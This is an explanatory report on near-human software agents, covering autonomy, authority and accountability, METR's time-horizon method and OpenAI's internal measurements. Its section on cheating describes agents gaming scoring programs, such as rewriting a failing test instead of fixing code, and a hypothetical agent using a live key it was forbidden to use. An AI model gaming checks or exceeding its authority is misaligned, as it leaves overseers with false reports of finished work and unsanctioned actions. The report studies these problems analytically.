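# Software agents that work at near-human level, and the people who answer for them

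## What a software agent is and what it means to answer for one

A software agent is a computer program, built around a language model, that takes a goal from a person and works towards it by acting on other software. It opens files, runs commands or sends messages, reads the results, and acts again until it stops. By late 2026, agents could finish some skilled tasks, especially in programming, that would take a person several hours, and could do so without further direction. The person or firm that sets an agent to work still has to answer for the result. Handing over work while remaining responsible for it is partly a problem of measuring what the agent can do and how often it fails, and partly a problem of management, morals and law.

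The term "software agent" has no standard definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, trace the disagreement back to the 1970s, when the term entered computer science, and compare two current definitions. OpenAI defines agents by what they do for the user, as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic defines them by how they are controlled, with the model itself directing the steps and choosing the tools. A program that calls a model at fixed points in a sequence an engineer wrote beforehand could meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for engineers, classes such a program as a workflow. The programmer Simon Willison once collected 211 definitions from people on Twitter. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, settled on a short one,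 that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". He thought that engineers now mostly shared this definition, though people in business often still meant a replacement for staff.

### The loop

A language model can only produce text. To act, it writes a request in a fixed format, and an ordinary program around it, called the harness, carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads next. The model's tools are the actions it can request. The record of requests and results serves as short-term memory. For longer-term memory, Willison thinks the most promising method is to give the model more tools, for saving and looking up information. The loop continues until the model reports that it has finished or needs help, or until it reaches a limit the engineers set, such as a maximum number of steps.

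In a hypothetical case, a firm of twenty people sells goods through its own online shop. The shop's software uses a payment library, a package of ready-made code that charges cards and sends refunds, and the firm needs to move to the library's new version. The work would take an engineer eight hours. The firm's only engineer gives the job to an agent, which must also release the change to the live shop.

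The agent first requests a search for every line of code that calls the library, and the harness returns a list of fourteen files. The agent then installs the new version in a copy of the shop and runs the automated tests, small programs that each check one behaviour. Three of the 212 tests fail because an order for €20 produced a charge of 20 cents. The model reads the error and requests the library's release notes, which state that the new version counts money in cents instead of euros. It edits the code for card charges and runs the tests again, and all of them pass.

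Nobody wrote that sequence down beforehand. The failed test led the agent to the release notes, which led it to the edit. Anthropic calls this feedback "ground truth" and considers it crucial at each step, because the agent has no other way to judge its progress. The loop therefore works only as well as its feedback. If the shop has no test for partial refunds and the agent overlooks the code for them, every test will still pass, even though a customer owed a €20 refund will get 20 cents.

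An agent can also hand parts of the work to other agents. In what Anthropic calls the orchestrator-workers arrangement, a central model breaks the job up as it goes, gives the parts to other models and combines what they return. One worker might convert the charges while another converts the refunds. The engineer sets only the overall goal, and the central model sets the workers' goals. Willison left "set by a user" out of his definition for this reason.

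Whoever does the dividing, the job falls into bounded pieces, or subtasks, roughly like this:

| Subtask | Engineer's time | How anyone can tell that it went well |
|---|---|---|
| Find every use of the library and list what has changed | 1 hour | Search of the code, comparison with the release notes |
| Convert the card charges | 2 hours | Automated tests |
| Convert the refunds | 1½ hours | Automated tests for full refunds, none for partial ones |
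| Write the missing tests | 1 hour | A person reads them |
| Try the whole shop with the payment provider's test cards | 1 hour | Orders and refunds in the test account |
| Release the change | ½ hour | Live payments go through |
| Watch the live shop and undo the release if payments fail | 1 hour | Payment records, and complaints that may arrive days later |

Up to the release, the agent works on a copy that the engineer can throw away. After it, a mistake moves customers' money.

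In *ReAct* (2022), the loop had a model alternate between reasoning and taking an action, such as querying Wikipedia. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026), a survey of the field, treats that closed loop as what separates an agent from a chatbot. The agents that people built this way in 2023 were unreliable. One likely reason, reported in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024), is that success depended mostly on how closely the worked examples in the instructions resembled the task, and a change as small as a synonym could make an agent fail. In September 2025, Willison's *Designing agentic loops* described coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex as "a genuine step change" because they could run and correct the code they had just written. Many of the most sophisticated agents of that year still worked in a single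 thread, but Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes systems of several agents that ran for hours. OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026, agents in its research organisation were running for 3.1 working days for every working day of human labour. That figure measures running time, not how much work the agents did.

### Capability, autonomy, authority and answerability

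Talk of an agent's "autonomy" often runs together four things that the engineer can change one at a time.

Capability is what the agent can do at its best. If the firm swaps in a better model, capability rises, but where the agent pauses, what it can access and who answers for it stay the same. Capability depends on the whole assembly, not just the model. When Anthropic's engineers built a coding agent, the model kept getting file locations wrong after it had moved to another folder. They fixed this without changing the model, by making the tool accept only full file paths.

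Autonomy is how much the agent does without asking or taking direction. The engineer can make it wait for her approval before every command, or let it run until it gets stuck. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that this is a design decision, not an automatic consequence of capability. A strong agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a weak one can run unattended on a simple, well-bounded job. They divide autonomy into five levels according to the user's role. Usage data give their view some support. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked before it stopped, and found that the longest 0.1% of stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases, so better models are unlikely to be the whole explanation. But the users and their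 tasks were changing over the same months, and Anthropic could not separate these effects.

Authority is what someone has permitted the agent to do, and with which accounts, data and money. The engineer can give the agent a copy of the code and a test account, or she can add the key to the live shop. The key makes the agent no more skilled, and need not change how often it asks. Feng and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that has nothing but a calculator and runs all day without supervision, next to one that has many tools and keeps stopping for feedback. (They call the power that tools confer "agency".)

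In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil compare agents with employees, who may be fully able to do a job and still need approval before they do it. Their framework rates an agent separately for capability and for "allowed autonomy", which combines how closely people supervise the agent with how widely it may act. Combining supervision and scope in one scale is convenient for a company that reviews many systems, but it hides a choice for the firm of twenty. The engineer could let the agent run all night with no access to the live shop, or give it access and approve every step.

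An agent may also be able to do things it has no authority to do. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "action space" for everything an agent can reach through its tools, its permissions and the systems it can communicate with. If the engineer has forbidden a release before Monday but left the live key in a file the agent can open, the agent can still release on Saturday, even though it isn't allowed to.

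Being answerable means having to explain what happened, put it right and bear the consequences. Who is answerable, and to whom, can also change while the agent, its settings and its keys stay the same. For example, the firm could hire a contractor to run the agent under a contract that makes the contractor repair any fault at its own cost. The contractor would then answer to the firm, but the customer who is €19.80 short would still turn to the shop.

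A software agent could take on only part of this obligation. It can produce an account of its steps, and it may be able to send the missing €19.80, but it has nothing of its own to lose, so the third part of the obligation cannot apply to it. Willison regards accountability as the one feature that remains unique to human staff, and cites the conclusion on a 1979 IBM training slide that a computer must therefore never make a management decision. Philosophers made similar arguments at a Montreal symposium summarised by Facal (2026) in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*. Alexis Morin-Martel, following P. F. Strawson, argued that social life depends on people treating one another as able to explain, apologise and account for themselves. Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre added that philosophers expect an agent to pursue its own ends, whereas an AI agent's goals come from outside, so using the word "agent"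 for both can confuse people about who is responsible.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that when an agent operates without routine human intervention, the organisation that delegated the authority is accountable. Whether someone can always fairly be blamed is a separate question, and those who doubt it speak of a responsibility gap. Liability, the part of answerability that a court or regulator can enforce, is also a separate question.

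### Four meanings of "near-human"

"Near-human level" may refer to the difficulty of the tasks an agent can finish, the quality of its results, its reliability, or the range of tasks it can do. An agent can match people in one of these respects and fall well short in another.

Equal difficulty means that the agent can complete tasks as demanding as those a skilled person completes. This is commonly measured by the time horizon, the length of task that an agent finishes at a stated success rate. Anthropic points out that the length is the person's working time, not the agent's. An agent that completes the library upgrade in forty minutes has still done an eight-hour task.

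Equal quality means that the result is as good as a competent person's. An upgrade can pass every test and still contain the conversion from euros to cents in fourteen places where a careful engineer would have written it once, which makes more work for whoever next changes the payment code. Automated tests verify whether code functions, but according to Anthropic's guide, a human has to review whether it suits the wider system. Some OpenAI researchers said that agents still produce "AI slop" that needs close review before anyone builds on it, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026), an account of a report that OpenAI published in November.

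Equal reliability means that the agent succeeds as consistently as a person would when given the same or similar work again. OpenAI estimated, in the same report, that its agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and at 35% of those that would take four to eight. The company warned that part of the rise may come from changes in what its researchers choose to delegate. These rates also don't show whether an agent's failures are predictable. An agent with a 35% success rate might always succeed at about a third of the tasks and never at the others, in which case the engineer can learn which jobs to hand over. It might instead have a 35% chance at each task, and then she has to check everything.

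Equal breadth means that the agent maintains its level across all the kinds of work in the person's job. OpenAI's figures are most uneven on this measure, as theSphrase "the jagged frontier" in the full title of its report, *Research acceleration* (2026), suggests. The agents completed 79% of assignments to monitor the training of a model, 35% of those to launch a training run, and 25% of those to write code for the systems that run finished models. Udinmwen (2026) reported this contrast in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering*. An engineer who saw the agent only monitor training would badly overestimate its ability to program.

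### Carrying out a task and deciding which task is worth doing

In all four comparisons, the task has already been chosen. Someone at the firm decided that the upgrade was worth a day's work, when that day could have been spent switching to a cheaper payment provider or fixing a checkout page that customers abandon halfway. The tests in the shop's software don't check that decision, and if it was wrong, the firm may not find out until months later, or ever.

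So far, agents have taken over much more of the work of carrying out tasks than of deciding what to do. At OpenAI, their use grew across the stages of research between January and August 2026, but high-level planning "remained rare", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points to a likely cause: agents have made progress where success is easy to verify, but in open-ended research it often is not, so a researcher has to test hunches, backtrack and try unconventional approaches.

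The division is not clear-cut, though. *Science at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists had sent to ChatGPT. When looking for a direction, the scientists often asked the model to propose what to investigate. For a specific research question, they typically supplied the question or idea themselves and asked the model to refine or evaluate it. These were conversations with an assistant, and the scientists could ignore any suggestion.

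While doing a job, an agent may have to make decisions that its instructions don't cover. During the upgrade, it may find that refunds on old orders work only with the old version of the library. It could keep both versions running for a few months, which would mean maintaining both, or convert the old orders, which risks damaging the firm's records. The engineer who asked for the upgrade didn't say which she preferred. Unless she told the agent to stop and ask, she has delegated that choice as well as the coding.

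## Measuring how hard a task an agent can finish alone

The engineer would want to know how likely the agent is to finish the eight-hour upgrade before she hands it over. The best-known estimates of this kind come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley. METR compares an agent's successes and failures with the time skilled people need for the same tasks, and uses the comparison to estimate the agent's time horizon.

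Ordinary benchmarks don't track progress well over many years. As David Rein of METR explained in *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, the tasks in a benchmark tend to be similarly difficult, so models fail most of them at first and later solve nearly all. The next benchmark then uses a different scale. Measuring tasks by how long they take a person can put a trivial question and a day's programming on the same scale.

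### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR begins by collecting tasks of very different lengths. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 170, mostly in software. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files, take seconds. One 56-minute task is to infer from examples the rules for converting data from one format to another, then write a program that does the conversion. One eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing financial trades run thirty times faster. A program scores every result.

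METR then times skilled people doing the tasks. In the original study, they had about five years' experience on average and knew the field but not the particular task. They made over 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times. If three people succeed in 4, 8 and 16 hours, the geometric mean is 8 hours, whereas the ordinary average is 9 hours 20 minutes. METR prefers the geometric mean because one very slow person affects it less. METR leaves out failed attempts, although Rein conceded that a competent person's failure is also a sign that the task is hard.

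Next, the agent attempts each task about eight times without help. Each run counts as a success or a failure. If the program gives a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at human performance.

The last step is to fit a curve that relates the agent's success to the human time:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and b is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Fitting the curve finds the values of h and b that best match the recorded successes and failures. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel and p is one half. The base-2 logarithm counts doublings, so going from one hour to two has the same effect as going from ten to twenty. The same fit gives the 80% horizon, the task length at which p is 0.8.

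### The eight-hour upgrade on the curve

Suppose the firm's agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours. The formula also needs a slope, b, which depends on the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon. Putting p = 0.8 into the formula gives b = ln 4 / log₂(h₅₀/h₈₀). Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A ratio of five gives a slope of about 0.6.

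For the upgrade, log₂ 12 − log₂ 8 is 0.585. Multiplying this by 0.6 gives 0.35, which corresponds to a 59% chance of success. The 80% horizon would be 2.4 hours.

Some agents have a flatter curve. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, which The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and only 27 minutes at 80%. That pair gives a slope of about 0.4. With the same 12-hour horizon, the two slopes predict:

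| Task's human time | Success with slope 0.6 | Success with slope 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| ½ hour | 94% | 86% |
| 1 hour | 90% | 81% |
| 2 hours | 82% | 74% |
| 4 hours | 72% | 65% |
| 8 hours | 59% | 56% |
| 24 hours | 35% | 40% |

The slope hardly changes the agent's predicted success rate on the upgrade, because eight hours is close to the horizon. It matters much more for the short pieces. With the flatter curve, the agent would fail about one in five one-hour tasks, twice as many as with the steeper one.

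The 59% is an average over tasks of that length in METR's collection, so the agent's chance of success on a particular task may be higher or lower. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined repeated runs of the same agent on the same task. If each run succeeded independently with the probability given by the curve, about 60% of the sets of runs would be all successes or all failures. In METR's data, 83% were. So if the agent fails at the upgrade once, it is more likely to fail again than the curve suggests, and the engineer shouldn't count on a second attempt succeeding.

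### The estimates from 2023 to November 2026

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's time horizon estimates as 4 minutes for GPT-4 (released March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). In May 2026, METR could give only a lower bound of 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. On its estimates page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it cautioned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

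The growth has been roughly exponential, but the rate depends on the years included. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a January revision with more tasks, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once a type of training called reinforcement learning took up a large part of the computing budget.

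METR published its next large update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR had added more open-ended tasks, as well as tasks that it estimated would take people far longer than any in the original collection. Models did worse on the update's tests of judgement than on coding. The horizon's doubling time was about 3.6 months, which amounts to a tenfold increase in a year. At the original doubling time of seven months, the horizon would have grown only about threefold. METR had changed its tasks since January, so the small difference from the 89-day doubling time is weak evidence of any slowing.

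### When the agent cheats

All of these estimates depend on what counts as a success. A scoring program checks for signs that the work is done, and an agent can sometimes produce those signs without doing the work. In the shop, for example, an agent could rewrite a failing refund test so that it passes, without fixing the refund code.

In June 2026, METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating. METR did not consider the results robust. Assuming a slope of 0.6, this agent would have a 57%, 87% or over 95% chance of completing an eight-hour task.

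An evaluator can count a cheating run as a failure, leave it out, or count it as a success, and each choice normally gives a longer time horizon than the one before. None is obviously right as a measure of capability. Counting the run as a failure understates what the agent can do if it might have completed the task honestly. Leaving cheating runs out is neutral only if agents cheat as often on tasks they could have completed as on tasks they couldn't, which seems unlikely. Counting them as successes measures the ability to satisfy the scoring program. For the firm, counting them as failures makes the most sense, because rewriting a test would leave the refunds as wrong as before.

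### Whether human time measures difficulty

The method assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for agents. In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Filan offered a counterexample. Multiplying 67 by 34 by hand and solving a simple differential equation each take a couple of minutes for someone who knows how, but far fewer people can solve the equation. Rein replied that METR wants to leave expertise out of the measure. He said models could already answer Olympiad questions that almost no one can answer, yet still failed at mundane errands with many steps. He thought the time an expert needs might come closer to capturing what makes those errands difficult, but he called this an open question.

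The critic Gary Marcus was harsher. His *The latest AI scaling graph* praised the care that went into METR's tasks but called the graph's premise flawed. One task he describes, which resembles the shop's problem, is to write code that matches payments across time zones and currencies without charging anyone twice. Its human time in METR's data is 23 hours 37 minutes. A reader can't tell from the time alone whether a task has one very hard step or hundreds of fiddly ones.

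METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for AI systems rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a human needs to complete it. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's own data, which covers 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They estimated each task's difficulty for the systems and let the relationship with human time follow a curve, which was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A system whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore made much less progress than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both have improved tenfold on METR's chart. The curve also predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than the straight line did, on all twelve measures they used.

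This problem is less serious for METR than it sounds. Human time still predicted difficulty well over the whole range. The correction mostly affected systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, from around the time of GPT-4, and the old and new curves nearly coincided for the strongest systems. Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute the exponential growth. They calculated an ability score for each system that doesn't use human time as its unit. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly. METR's chart therefore seems to have tracked some real ability, even where "minutes of human work" described it poorly.

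The assumption has less support outside software. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR found only a weak relation between human time and success when it tried the method on questions about videos. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies the method to a set of mathematical programming puzzles. It recommends treating horizons as summaries of one benchmark, because they depend on the human baseline, the kind of task and the mix of attempts.

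For a firm, the choice of human baseline may be the biggest problem. Kwa and colleagues gave a small set of METR's own programming jobs to the code's maintainers and to outside contractors. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. The agents performed as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times predicted. If the engineer's eight hours reflect her knowledge of the firm's code, an outsider might need 40 to 144 hours. With a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 0.6, the predicted success rate falls from 59% at eight hours to 26% at 40 hours and 10% at 144 hours. The comparison came from a handful of jobs in one organisation, so these numbers shouldn't be taken literally. But an engineer who uses her own working time as t will probably be too optimistic.

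### Tidy tasks

METR's tasks have clear instructions and a result that a program can score. Lee points out that office work is often connected to other work, that its goal may change halfway through, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether it went well. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, considers the tasks so contrived that the chart is almost no help in predicting whether AI will replace many workers. Much of his argument comes from METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones: the agent never has to deal with other agents, it rarely has to conserve a limited resource, and few of the tasks penalise mistakes. Mistakes in the upgrade have consequences as soon as the agent releases it to the live shop.

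METR's main reply rests on a test by Kwa and colleagues, who rated the longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Agents did worse on the messier tasks, even after allowing for length. But their performance improved over time at a similar rate on the messier and tidier halves, with no sign of a plateau in the messier half. This is decent evidence that the trend isn't an artefact of the tidiest tasks, but weaker evidence about ordinary work, because a program had to be able to score even the messiest tasks.

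Rein also defended METR's focus on software. METR worries most about risks that involve programming, cybersecurity and AI research, and results in those fields are easier to check. He accepted that developers focus on the same fields, so the estimates may overstate the models' abilities, but he expected methods that work there to carry over at least partly to other work.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that scoring by program selects for clear-cut tasks and so makes agents look better than they are at real work. The 35% success rate that OpenAI estimated for its own four-to-eight-hour research tasks fits his argument. But measurements can also understate what agents can do when tasks are well-defined enough. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, written by a member of METR's staff in March 2026, notes that agents had written a web browser and a compiler, imperfectly,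 when each would take a person weeks or months. Both jobs had very exact specifications, and the agents did better on them than their measured horizons suggested.

The payment upgrade has some of both: the conversion of card charges is mostly tidy, and the untested partial refunds are not.

### Too few long tasks

To locate a 50% horizon, METR needs tasks that the agent usually completes and tasks that it usually fails, and by early 2026 it was running out of the latter. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, but Lee found that the confidence interval ran from 5 hours to 66. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," Rein wrote. With the slope held at 0.6, the agent's chance of completing the eight-hour upgrade is 40% at the low end of that interval and 86% at the high end, so an engineer couldn't tell from this estimate whether to expect failure or success.

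*Time Horizon 1.1* had raised the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31, out of 228, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) accepted that much longer ones were needed. Timing long tasks takes a lot of work, because someone has to spend days on each one and several people have to succeed for the average to be reliable. For 29% of the 228 tasks, METR had too few successes or no usable timings, and used an expert's estimate instead. One of these estimates was for a cybersecurity task that Rein counted among the hardest. Witkin also objects to the timings METR did collect, because they come from a small sample of people he considers METR's peers.

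METR is more confident of the trend than of any single value. Kwa and colleagues explain that if the tasks in the collection happen to be unusually easy, every agent's horizon comes out too long, but the growth rate hardly changes. Even if every horizon were ten times too long, agents would reach the reported horizons only about two years later than reported at the original doubling time, or one year later at a doubling time of 3.6 months. This is a good defence of using the trend to forecast AI progress, but it doesn't help the engineer much, since she needs to know what one agent can do this week.

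It also depends on the longer tasks behaving like the shorter ones. A month before METR's November update, Nguyen and Fithian saw no reason to assume this. The longest task in the data they used took 30 hours. Beyond that, the curve relating difficulty to human time might flatten again or become much steeper. If it flattened, a modest gain in ability would look like an enormous gain in hours. The new tasks are in this range, and their lengths are largely estimates. In March, the METR staff member had doubted that the evaluation team could make enough new software tasks of the old kind to measure agents through the end of the year.

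### Two misreadings

The hours in METR's horizon are how long the tasks took the people METR timed, but they are easy to mistake for the agent's running time. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter, told its readers that METR measures how long an AI can "stay on task" before it makes mistakes. An agent with a 12-hour horizon might run all night and make no progress. Anthropic's 45-minute stretches of work in Claude Code are running times, so it makes no sense to compare them with METR's hours.

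The horizon also doesn't measure the share of a job that an agent can take over. Twelve hours is longer than the engineer's working day, but an agent with that horizon may still be unable to do her day's work. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objected to this reading of the horizon when METR published its estimate for Claude Mythos Preview. He wrote that the chart covers software tasks and not most of the other things a person can do in 16 hours. A software engineer may also manage projects that last for months or years.

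He added that 50% is a low bar. With a 12-hour horizon at 50% and a slope of 0.6, the same curve gives a horizon of about 24 minutes at 95%. The shortest subtask in the upgrade, the half-hour release to the live shop, is longer than that. But Kwa and colleagues said they had too little data to measure horizons at such high success rates with confidence.

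## Finding out how agents do on real work

METR builds or selects its tasks so that a program can score them. Other studies take jobs that people needed done anyway and check how the agents' work turned out. OpenAI has published two such studies of agents in its own research organisation, on 6 September and 18 November 2026. Other researchers have collected jobs from professionals and given the same jobs to agents. Agents usually look weaker in these studies than on METR's chart, but some of the gap comes from differences in what the studies count.

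### OpenAI's records of its own agents

OpenAI explained its method in September. The tasks came from its researchers' everyday use of agents, where "researcher" meant anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. An AI classifier looked for evidence of each task's outcome and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long it estimated a person would have taken to do them, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

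Nobody timed people doing these tasks, which METR does for its own, and an AI system did the judging. Leaving out the uncertain cases could also distort the result. If they made up a fifth of all tasks, a 46% success rate among the rest could mean an overall rate from 37% to 57%.

OpenAI updated its methodology for the November report, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), so the rates in the two reports can't be compared directly. Under the new method, coding agents' success rate without human intervention rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on two-to-four-hour tasks, and from 13% to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks.

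These averages cover widely different rates for monitoring training runs (79% from 1 August to 18 October), launching them (35%) and writing code to run finished models (25%). TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also gives rates for broader categories: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The firm might guess from these rates that its agent will be better at watching the live shop after the release than at converting the refunds, but it can only guess, because OpenAI's systems have little in common with a small online shop.

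OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, which could matter a great deal. Suppose an agent succeeds at half of clearly specified tasks and a tenth of vague ones, and never improves. If a third of the tasks it receives are clear, its success rate will be 23%. If the researchers then learn to keep most of the vague tasks for themselves, so that nine in ten of the agent's tasks are clear, the rate will be 46%. That would reproduce the entire rise in the two-to-four-hour group.

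Better models probably account for a good deal of the real rise in the success rate, since models also improved on fixed tests during 2026. By September, OpenAI had noticed that researchers were delegating longer and more high-level tasks, which would tend to lower the success rate if those tasks were harder. Still, its figures don't separate the effect of better models from the effect of task choice.

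The November rates also exclude tasks that an agent completed with help. In September, OpenAI reported that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. The unaided rate understates how useful an agent is to an engineer who is at her desk anyway and willing to correct it now and then, but it is the right measure if she wants to start the upgrade on Friday evening and go home.

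### What the researchers thought of the work

OpenAI also asked its researchers about the agents, and their answers were mixed. They criticised the agents' research judgement, experiment planning and software quality. TechRadar reports that assignments that looked complete could contain mistakes that took a lot of correcting. Yet in one internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career engineer's help plus a 2024 model, according to Infobae. In a separate survey of 101 people, described in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months' access to frontier agents.

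These answers are compatible if researchers lose little when an attempt fails. More than two thirds of them had at least four agents running at once at their daily peak, so they could throw away a bad result and still have several others. But they don't pay for their agents. At list prices, the median researcher's use in October came to $2,400 a day, which few firms of twenty people could afford for one engineer. The researchers also work for the company that makes the agents, and the loss of 40% of their colleagues was hypothetical.

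The researchers were also asked whose ideas had mattered in building two recent models. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, researchers in pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) credited people with every central idea they named, though models had helped carry those ideas out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the same day as the November report, pretraining researchers described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

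Researchers in post-training, which shapes a model's behaviour after pretraining, and in safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named, for both models. One interviewee had "no confidence" that people would keep their lead in ideas for long. These findings rely on what a sample of researchers remembered, and credit for an idea that came out of a conversation is hard to divide even between two people. They are reasonable evidence that agents had begun to contribute ideas in one part of OpenAI's research by November, but not that agents were choosing its direction.

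### Naam's argument that benchmarks overstate what agents can do

The writer Ramez Naam believes that data of this kind discredit the benchmark charts. His *The Real World vs the Graphs* combines OpenAI's figures with a similar chart that Google DeepMind published when it released Gemini Argon. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is adjusted upward to account for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faulty tools. He calculates that benchmark-based estimates are 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure.

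A rough calculation supports Naam's figure of 16 minutes. METR's curve has two unknowns, the horizon and the slope, so two success rates are enough to fix it. If OpenAI's two groups of tasks have typical lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the geometric midpoints), the October rates of 46% and 35% give a slope of 0.46. The 50% horizon is then about 2.2 hours and the 80% horizon about 16 minutes. The 80% figure is extrapolated to tasks much shorter than any in the two groups, so the close match is partly luck. The gap between the two horizons also shows how much the result depends on the success rate Naam chose.

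The benchmark side of his comparison is less certain. On the METR chart he reproduces, the 80% horizon reaches 4 hours with Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, which is 15 times his figure for OpenAI. To estimate horizons for newer models, he uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Among the models METR had measured, the 80% horizon doubled with every five points on the index. Newer models are stronger, so the true ratio is probably above 15, but the figure of 33 assumes that this pattern holds beyond the range where METR could measure horizons well.

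Even if the ratio is right, it compares different things. METR says its human task times are for someone with little or no prior context, such as a new hire or a freelance contractor, whereas OpenAI's researchers know their own code. In the comparison by Kwa and colleagues, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. If OpenAI's time estimates reflect how fast its own staff work, that difference alone would reduce Naam's ratio of 33 to between two and seven. Naam acknowledges the effect and estimates it at up to ten times, but he treats the remaining gap as a major discrepancy.

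The tasks were also chosen differently. METR runs an agent on a fixed collection, whereas a researcher decides each time whether to involve one. She may not bother with a ten-minute job that would take nearly as long to explain. She may also give the agent a problem she couldn't solve, since she loses little if it fails. Both habits would make agents look worse on short tasks. But researchers who have learned what agents are good at will avoid hopeless requests, which makes agents look better. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which effect is larger.

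Finally, success means different things in the two sets of figures. In METR's tests, the agent succeeds if its result passes a scoring program. In OpenAI's November figures, it has to satisfy the classifier and finish without human intervention, though some interventions may happen because the request was unclear. Naam's adjustment allows for some of this, and he is right that it changes little. If one task in ten had been impossible from the start, the rough estimate above would rise only from 16 minutes to 26.

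He also finds that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts. Slower growth would be a more serious problem for the forecasts than a constant gap, since even a large constant gap only delays them by a few doublings. But four months is short, and the researchers were changing what they delegated. If they handed over harder work as the agents improved, the success rate on tasks of a given length would have risen slowly even with rapid progress.

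Naam is right that a manager shouldn't read a benchmark horizon as the length of job an agent can take over. He goes too far when he calls the charts wrong, though he grants they may be "narrowly correct" about the benchmark. METR has written that it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A 33-fold difference between a benchmark and one company's research would fit easily within that range.

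### Why one test gives 71% and another 16%

Two other tests compare agents with professionals, mostly outside software, and at first sight they seem to contradict each other.

OpenAI introduced GDPval in September 2025. The test has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to America's GDP (Arora, 2025, *GDPVAL*). Professionals from those occupations wrote the tasks. Other professionals compare the model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which.

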